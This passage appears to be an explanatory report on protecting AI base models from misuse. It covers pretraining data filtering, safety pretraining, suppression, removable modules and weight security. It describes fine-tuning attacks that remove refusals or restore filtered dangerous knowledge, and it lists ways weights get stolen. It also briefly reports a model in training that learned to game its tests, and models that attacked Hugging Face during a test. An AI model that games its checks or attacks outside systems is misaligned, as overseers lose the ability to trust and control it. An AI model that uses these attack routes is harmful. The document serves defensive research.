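The summary also doesn't specify whether the baseline is the unfiltered model before or after the attack. If every model improved, a filtered model could score above the original baseline but below the improved one. The safest reading is that the attack restored part of the missing knowledge but left the filtered models with less of it than the unfiltered model.

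The same attack overcame circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, and returned the model to its baseline after only a little training. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage over such methods at more than tenfold. But they write that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. That is about 1/1,800 of the model's pretraining data, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to struggle most with finding good text on the subject. As a precaution, they published their models but not the documents they had filtered out. They do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data and hope mainly to stop attackers who have little of it.

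A milder test gives better evidence that the knowledge was missing. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which has no special connection with dangerous biology. The circuit-breaking models soon recovered their biology scores, because circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without removing it, and almost any change to the weights could uncover it. The filtered models' scores didn't change. A company that adapts a filtered base model to its own work therefore shouldn't bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident, and neither should someone who trains it on ordinary conversations.

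Adding false information to the training data did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with wrong facts and added these versions to the final training mixture, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. On several tests, the misinformed models scored higher than models trained only on filtered data. The false papers may have made them familiar enough with the style of biology to guess better.

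Filtering also limits only what a model learns in training, so the model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the matching summary in the prompt, they scored close to the unfiltered model, so an attacker who already has the relevant papers may not need to train the model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but all the defences failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then gave it the summary.

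Other attempts at filtering have gone less well. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning restored a filtered ability in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Casper and colleagues add that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter a great deal, but companies seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it.

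### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents wastes text. An article on water-saving farms may mention salmonella once, and the developer must either lose the article or keep the mention. Rathi and Radford measured this in educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to remove. Only about 23 per cent of the pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn more from short passages than one might expect. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through its English training text.

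Their alternative is to filter individual tokens. A quantity called the loss measures how badly a model predicts each token, and pretraining adjusts the weights to lower it. Token filtering adds a switch to each term:

**loss = − sum over tokens t of mₜ × log p(token t, given the tokens before it)**

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and m is 0 for tokens on the forbidden subject and 1 for all others. When m is 0, the model gets no correction for that token.

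Suppose a sentence reads "the nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", and the filter marks "insert the catheter" as medical. Under loss masking, the training program doesn't train the model to predict those three words, but the model still processes them when it predicts "before lunch", so it may learn something about catheters from how they affect the rest of a text. Under token removal, the program also replaces the marked words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. Removal keeps out more information but leaves gaps in the sentences.

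Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impossible, and a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into patterns people can describe. They found 600 patterns related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens to catch whole phrases. This method was too slow for the entire collection, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier's output differed from those labels on about 11 per cent of tokens.

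The researchers chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to lose their knowledge of medicine but keep related subjects, especially biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so even the largest was about a quarter the size of the models in the whole-document experiment.

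For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest models trained on token-filtered data scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and just as well in other sciences and the humanities.

The experiment also comes closer than *Deep Ignorance* to testing a restart. O'Brien and colleagues left their models as base models, whereas Rathi and Radford trained theirs on 460,000 examples of ordinary conversation and then asked them common health questions. Token filtering cut the correctness of the resulting assistants' health answers at least tenfold, but they handled ordinary requests about as well as the unfiltered assistant. Asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. This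 fits the argument for filtering, since post-training made the base model talk like an assistant but didn't supply the missing knowledge.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token removal produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. These figures do not measure how much more computing an attacker would need to recover the knowledge.

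To calculate it, take a filtered model and note how much computing its pretraining used. Measure its loss on medical text. Then work out how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

**computing used by the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss**

Suppose pretraining the largest model takes 7,000 hours. After token removal, it predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour, and after document filtering, about as well as one trained for 233 hours. The slowdown therefore describes how inefficient filtered pretraining is as a way of learning medicine, and the developer wants it to be inefficient. The paper's appendix gives the inverse of this ratio.

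An attacker would take the finished model, which already contains knowledge of grammar, chemistry and a good deal of biology, and train it directly on medical text rather than repeat the filtered pretraining. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning each protected model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model, then comparing the amounts of text needed. They also attacked models protected with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier.

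| Protection (1.8 billion parameters) | Compute slowdown in pretraining | Text needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | not applicable | 1 |
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | not stated | 3 |
| Token removal | more than 7,000 | 13 |

Measured by slowdown, token removal looks more than 200 times as strong as document filtering, but against an actual attack it was about nine times as strong. That is still a large improvement, but a developer who quoted the 7,000 figure as a security margin would badly mislead people. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, document filtering was only slightly better than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than tenfold. The two experiments used different subjects, filters and comparison methods. Rathi and Radford also kept training until the knowledge had fully returned, while O'Brien and colleagues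 stopped after a fixed amount of training.

The slowdown grew with model size, because extra compute improved the filtered models' medical predictions less than it improved the unfiltered models'. But bigger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. RMU weakened faster than filtering as models grew, so filtering's lead over it widened.

The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. The models covered about two orders of magnitude in compute, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so the calculation seems to extend the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one trained. The trend might also fail for larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the benefit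 may not keep growing up to the size of a leading system.

Filtering also became much less effective when the researchers deliberately corrupted a small share of the labels. A developer can compensate for labeling mistakes by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then loses some ability in every subject.

Filtering also works much better when it starts early. When the researchers left the first 40 per cent of pretraining unfiltered, the slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten. A developer therefore has to choose the forbidden subjects before pretraining starts, and can't protect an existing base model this way without training a new one. Since most of the benefit comes early, Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could finish a filtered model and then teach the missing subject to a separate version for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably easy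 for the developer and still hard for an attacker. But if that version leaked, it would be as dangerous as an unfiltered model, so the developer would have to guard it just as carefully.

### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

Critics of filtering object that a model has to understand a danger to recognise it. An assistant that was never trained on text about nerve agents might not notice that a question concerns one, and might give a confident, wrong answer instead of declining. Related evidence comes from several studies, which found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly.

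Rathi and Radford tested the objection in two ways. They first checked whether a simple classifier could tell medical from non-medical words from a filtered model's internal activity. It did this almost as well as with an unfiltered model, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. They then trained their largest assistants to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both.

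The assistant trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The one trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered assistant. The one trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. In a variant where the models only had to produce a single refusal signal, document filtering came closer to the other methods. On these results, the objection doesn't hold for token removal but partly holds for document filtering, the method researchers have tested at the larger scale.

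Rathi and Radford think that refusing an unfamiliar subject is easier than recognising toxicity. Toxic writing mostly uses ordinary words, so recognising it depends on how the writer uses them. Refusing a missing subject only requires detecting words that the model has hardly ever seen. This would also explain why, in their tests, the filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling whether a passage came from neurology or from research on infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer questions about strokes while refusing those about viruses.

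The objection matters less for the base model than it seems to. Refusals are useful in the developer's finished assistant, where they keep ordinary users from receiving confident but wrong answers. Anyone who starts again from the base model to misuse it will leave refusals out anyway, and a confident but wrong answer about a pathogen helps an attacker no more than a refusal would.

A more serious limit is that many kinds of misuse need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They tested this on two small models built by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other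 to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with a series of bad examples in the prompt. Someone who starts from a base model with no useful knowledge of viruses can therefore still train it to write fluent scam emails.

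## The case for training safety and resistance into the base

Besides leaving text out of the training data, a developer can build protection into the model during pretraining, so that no capable checkpoint exists without it. Anyone who obtained the base model would then have to undo the protection before misusing it.

Researchers have tried teaching safe behaviour during pretraining, training the model to be bad at a dangerous subject, and confining knowledge of the subject to parts of the model that the developer can delete. Teaching safe behaviour is the most ambitious, since it might also prevent misuse that needs no special knowledge.

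### Teaching a base model to decline

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and rewrote the harmful parts instead of discarding them. For text rated 1 to 3, a language model kept the facts but added context and explained the risks. For example, the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. The team also turned these dialogues into short articles on ethics. They included all of this in the pretraining data, so the model learned from refusals before post-training.

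The team also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag whenever text turned harmful. SafeBeam, a method of generating text, uses these predictions. At each step it compares several possible continuations by the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter base model was safer before any post-training. It complied with 11 per cent of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 44 per cent for an ordinary base model. So pretraining can give a base model some refusals, which it could then lose, although an ordinary base model has none.

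Post-training that included safety examples then brought the share of harmful requests answered close to zero for all the models. The difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken refusals. The table gives the share after this fine-tuning for each successive change to the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered (%) |
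|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8 |

Training only on the safest text made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. This supports the objection that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise harm, at least when the aim is to shape its behaviour rather than to withhold knowledge.

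For a leaked base model, the 20 per cent figure is more relevant than the 8 per cent one. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says the tags are designed to work with SafeBeam and are much less effective without it. Someone running the weights on their own computer can generate text however they like, so they have no reason to use SafeBeam.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training has to begin at the start of pretraining. The researchers used models of the same size and 600 billion tokens of text, and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

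The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With the standard method, the safest base models were those that started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training, and the least safe was the one trained on safe text throughout. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best. Starting early didn't reduce general ability, since the average score on seven tests was 37.2 per cent with safety data from the beginning and 36.1 per cent without any.

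Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Models that started safety training later also saw less safety data, which complicates the comparison, but the amount of data alone doesn't explain the results.

### What deliberate fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning on mathematics is a mild test, because nobody doing it is trying to remove the safeguards. In a harsher test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model released by Maini's team on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in a separate test, and with more than 60 per cent even when it used SafeBeam. An ordinary model also ended up above 75 per cent. Safety pretraining made the model's refusals more resistant to accidental damage but gave little protection against an attacker.

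Li and colleagues argue that rewriting or removing harmful text can't be enough, because models can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, since a patient might need the warning, but classed naming such a drug as harmful when the request was for something that causes heart failure.

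Researchers trained a small model without any text that ran in the harmful direction. After harmless fine-tuning, it still gave harmful answers to 43.2 per cent of the requests, apparently by reversing what it had learned about side effects. Removing every mention of dangerous effects cut this to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

Their alternative is to make the model check itself. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. After each passage they inserted the classifier's verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category of harm where one applied. After an unsafe verdict they added the marker that ends a text, so the model learned to stop there. Post-training used the same format. In the invented world, this cut harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2 per cent and left accuracy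 on harmless questions at 75 per cent.

It also seemed to work in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model complied with only 7 per cent of harmful requests. But Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a customer who could submit training data to a company without holding the weights. The company could add about 30 of its own safety examples to the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, compliance rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to 20.75 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. Anyone with a published or stolen checkpoint can leave both measures out, so the higher figures apply to them.

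Casper and colleagues see the same division across the research on training data, where protection lasts for technical knowledge but not for behaviour. A likely reason is that an attacker has to supply missing knowledge, but a model that can already write persuasive emails needs only a few examples to start writing fraudulent ones.

None of these experiments measures a restart directly, because all three teams included safety examples in post-training, which someone restarting would leave out. The results after harmless fine-tuning suggest that an assistant trained carelessly from a safety-pretrained base would be somewhat safer than usual. But someone who wants a harmful assistant can add harmful examples, which largely removes the protection.

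*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a related method to make the model less likely to misbehave on its own. It adds synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data, with only a marginal effect on general ability. This may be worth doing, but it is not designed to stop someone from retraining the model for misuse.

### Training against a subject

Knowledge has proved easier to protect than behaviour, so the next idea is to go beyond filtering and use the removed documents as negative examples. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) followed Rathi and Radford in using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier ranked educational web pages by how medical they were, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked pages until they had taken out 20 per cent of all tokens. Ordinary pretraining used only the remaining pages.

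At regular intervals, the training program also took a step designed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The two kinds of step are, in simplified form:

**ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × g(remaining text)**

**suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × g(medical text)**

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the size of an ordinary step, and g for the gradient, which points towards larger prediction errors on that text. Suppression moves the weights along the gradient, the opposite direction from ordinary training, and c sets how strong the suppression is.

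In the main experiments, the researchers ran one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps from the start of training, which added about 2 per cent to the computation. They set c to 5, or 3 for the largest model. The ordinary training between suppression steps repairs much of the damage to other subjects. The researchers also tried six other, more elaborate methods, such as training the model to be as uncertain as possible about medical text, but the simple method gave the best balance of resistance and general ability.

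The suppression steps used only the most medical quarter of the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi chose a strict threshold because the model is trained to do badly on any harmless page that is included. In a test, 94 per cent of the pages above the threshold were medical, but the threshold missed about half of all medical pages.

Training programs keep a running record of recent gradients and use it to smooth each step. When ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, the smallest model's errors on biology text rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each type had its own. Sharing the record did not increase resistance.

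To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without any filtering. They tuned this attack separately for each model to make it as quick as possible. The table shows how many million medical tokens each model needed. Token filtering is Rathi and Radford's method of removing single words and phrases. RMU is the unlearning method described earlier, applied here to the filtered model after pretraining.

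| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, even though the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model. No other method in the table worked nearly as well. Unlearning after pretraining, with the same amount of medical text, added little to filtering at any size. This is the best evidence so far that the same text can do more good during pretraining than after it.

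The absolute figures are much less impressive. Every model eventually recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.010 per cent of the largest model's pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack on filtered models, nearly 150 times as many. A 20-fold increase is valuable only if the starting amount is already a burden to the attacker, and here it was 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

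The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model scored lower than the model with document filtering throughout the longest attack, of about 16 million tokens. But by the end it scored no lower than the model with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining suppression with token filtering, which they haven't yet tried. They trained each model only once and didn't test a dangerous subject.

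### The damage to neighbouring subjects

Training a model to be bad at medicine could easily make it bad at biology too. The next table shows how much worse the largest models were at producing correct answers to exam questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. Higher numbers mean worse performance, so a developer wants a high number for medicine and low numbers for other subjects.

| Method (1.03 billion parameters) | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
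|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Suppression harmed biology slightly more than document filtering did, but less than the other two methods. It had little effect on general subjects, and the model's prediction errors on ordinary web text rose by only 0.01. In the smallest model, suppression did more harm to biology, which worsened by 1.01, and produced a smaller gain in resistance, only threefold. If this trend continues, larger models would separate the two subjects more cleanly, but a model with a billion parameters is far too small to show how a leading system would behave.

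Filter errors could do more damage here than in filtering alone, because a harmless page put in the suppression set by mistake trains the model away from useful knowledge, rather than just removing a little useful text. Medical pages that the filter misses stay in the ordinary training data, and suppression can offset them only if its effects spread beyond the pages in the suppression set.

### Checkpoints from before the protection

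Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. Starting later made the models more resistant to attack. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the start meant the attacker needed 13.5 times as much text as with filtering alone. Suppression that began 60 per cent of the way through raised this to 16 times. The later start also harmed the model's performance in biology more, by 1.02 instead of 0.70.

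A developer looking only at the finished model might accept that trade. But developers save checkpoints throughout pretraining, and one saved just before the 60 per cent mark would have had no suppression. It should be about as easy to attack as a model protected only by filtering. This is an inference, since the researchers measured only finished models. If it is right, starting late makes the final checkpoint about 18 per cent more resistant but leaves the earlier ones with no benefit from suppression.

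How much that matters depends on what the earlier checkpoints can do. A thief who took a checkpoint from 60 per cent of the way through training could fine-tune it directly, or continue pretraining it without the suppression steps. For a large model, finishing the last 40 per cent would be expensive, but the thief would not have to pay for the first 60. A checkpoint from the first few per cent of training would be of little use to a thief.

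The same reasoning applies to safety pretraining that begins 20 per cent of the way through, but less strongly, because the early checkpoints contain less knowledge and deliberate fine-tuning removes the protection from the final model anyway. A developer who wants every capable checkpoint protected should therefore start early, even if starting later gives better results on the finished model. Otherwise, the developer has to delete the earlier checkpoints or guard them as closely as an ordinary base model.

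### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering and suppression both leave the developer without a model that knows the subject, which is a loss if vaccine researchers or security teams need one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to keep the knowledge but make it removable, by controlling which weights can change in response to which text. If all the learning from virology papers goes into one small part of the model, deleting that part should remove most of the virology.

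The method depends on an effect the researchers call absorption, in which a part of the model that has specialised in a subject also learns related material that nobody directed to it. In one experiment, they routed learning from only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. That number also came to be associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once one part of the model is useful for predicting a certain kind of text, the model gains less from learning the same thing elsewhere.

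Cloud and colleagues then tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of units and deleted those units after training. The deletion made the model worse at everything, so they repaired it by training it on a little ordinary text. They then attacked it by retraining it on two virology documents. Its prediction errors remained 0.182 higher than before on virology papers and 0.032 higher on general text. The result shows that the method can target a subject, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

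*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The method reserves a small part of every layer for the subject the developer may want to remove, and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved part | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | Learns | Does not learn |
| Uncertain | Learns | Learns |
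| Confidently labelled as something else | Switched off | Learns |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved part for some of the ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Masking tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. A filter would have let the model learn from all of them. With masking, the final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

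They then used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge fully, compared with 13 million for RMU and 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched masking at 92 million, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Masking was therefore as hard to reverse as the stricter filter and more selective, but it needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

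### One training run, several models

A developer may have several dangerous subjects and different groups of trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to this case with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core and one small module for each restricted subject:

**output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …**

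Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 16 combinations from a single training run, so a hospital could use the model with virology on and cybersecurity off.

During training, a virology paper activates the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The core gets some exposure because the two work together better when it knows a little about the subject. The core always learns from general text, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally active alongside it, so that the core works equally well with or without a module.

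The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer using filtering would have to train five models to get one version without any of the subjects and one for each. GRAM came close to all five by training only one model. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on roughly half a million tokens of the missing subject, GRAM's removals also held up about as well as filtering, whereas an unlearning method lost most of its effect.

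GRAM was clearly better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With only half the data labelled, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training. The GRAM model predicted it only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through, so it still retained much of what the developer wanted to remove.

The researchers repeated the comparison in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The 5-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of the experiments on suppression or removable parts, but the team had the resources for only one run at each of the two largest sizes. They measured how well the models predicted text and didn't test what anyone could do with them. They also don't know how GRAM interacts with post-training, which might strengthen or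 weaken the separation between core and modules.

### The complete checkpoint

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest. This would protect the base model in much the same way as filtering, since anyone who started from it would have to restore the missing subject. The developer must delete the modules rather than just switch them off, because anyone with the whole file can bring a subject back to the level of an ordinary model, without any training, by gradually turning its module's setting from 0 to 1.

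GRAM does not protect against theft of the complete model. That model exists throughout pretraining, and every saved checkpoint contains the modules. In the cost formula min(R + min(S, B), O), the cost of restoring missing knowledge, R, may be high for the published version, but it is zero for someone who steals the complete one. This too is reasoning, not an experimental result, but it follows directly from how the method works. GRAM allows a developer to publish a safer base model while keeping a dangerous one, which needs as much protection as an ordinary base model.

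The developer can reduce the exposure after training by storing the modules separately from the core, or by destroying them if nobody needs them. The developer could instead train the core on filtered text and then train a small add-on for each subject, which is close to what Rathi and Radford suggested for trusted users. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, although the add-ons interfered with one another when several were switched on. It also has a security advantage that their tests don't measure, because the core is never trained on the labelled dangerous text and a thief who takes it without the add-ons gets only a filtered model.

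A developer can also try to move a model's knowledge of a subject into removable parts after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this for models built from many small networks called experts, only some of which are active at a time. It sends new learning from hazardous text to designated experts and trains the original experts on general text without the designated ones, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fades. The developer doesn't have to pretrain again, but the original base model still contains the hazardous knowledge. If that model has leaked or the developer has published it, an attacker can use it instead of the new version.

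## The case for controlling who gets the checkpoint

Most of the protections described so far still leave the developer with a file it must keep secure, such as the copy from just before hardening or the complete model with its removable modules in place. This suggests the simpler position that no safeguard built into the weights will stop a capable person who has them, so protecting a base model means controlling who has it.

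The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on theft for this reason in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Building a leading model takes vast amounts of computing and data. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's design, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Buying the machines costs more. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, takes at least $200,000 worth of processors, although a thief could rent them.

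Few researchers dispute that a determined attacker with the checkpoint can remove trained refusals. Whether an attacker can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data is more contested. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still had less knowledge of hazardous biology than the unfiltered one after a long attack. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removes some dangerous text from its training data and says in its February 2026 risk report that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. People disagree more about whether a company can keep control of the checkpoint, and how much everyone else loses by not having it. The case for restricting access also depends on attackers having no easily available substitute.

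### Guarding the file

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to keep it out.

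Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. Solaiman and colleagues give the size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, as about 1.3 terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take 15 days, which gives the owner time to notice. For this reason, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. It also requires a second employee to approve access to weights and allows only approved software on staff computers.

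A base model should be easier to isolate than a finished product, because customers need online access only to the product. But engineers need ready access to earlier checkpoints. In February 2026, Anthropic went back to a three-day-old checkpoint after finding that a model in training was learning to game its tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Keeping old checkpoints within easy reach makes such repairs faster but leaves more copies that a thief could steal.

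Data-centre security standards have been slow to adapt to AI. One gap the Foundation for American Innovation lists is that existing standards do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data. The US standards agency NIST released a first draft of recommendations for AI data centres in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

The developer also has to guard the finished model just as well, since a thief could strip its safeguards cheaply.

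### Which thieves the developers can stop

Anthropic designed its stronger protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The insider exclusion is large because it covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

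The company's next report, six months later, said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such insiders or state attackers who exploit newly discovered software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for any model that could significantly help people make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In February, it judged that its models hadn't reached that threshold.

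Developers also depend on other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud provider that hosts them. This seems right for any provider whose staff or systems could access the unencrypted weights, and a developer can't remove this risk by improving security at its own offices.

Anthropic expects model theft to become harder to prevent, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. New data centres give attackers more places to target, and better models attract stronger attackers. Closing other routes, for example by checking customers more strictly, also gives people who want a model without safeguards more reason to steal one.

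Developers have responded to the threat of theft by tightening security. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its more capable models in August. Both companies now also have to consider their own models as possible intruders. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the new measures would stop a state that made stealing a base model a priority.

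### Use without possession

A developer that keeps the weights can still let outsiders use the model through an interface on its own servers. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the developer can then monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. It can also give trusted people more access than the public. In August 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the two have identical weights and that Fable has broader filters around it, so a thief who took the weights of either would get the same model.

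A vetted release is only as secure as its least secure participant. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) had already learned that the model existed because a security lapse exposed details in a public database. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. This may be the same incident as the forum's. The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took the weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

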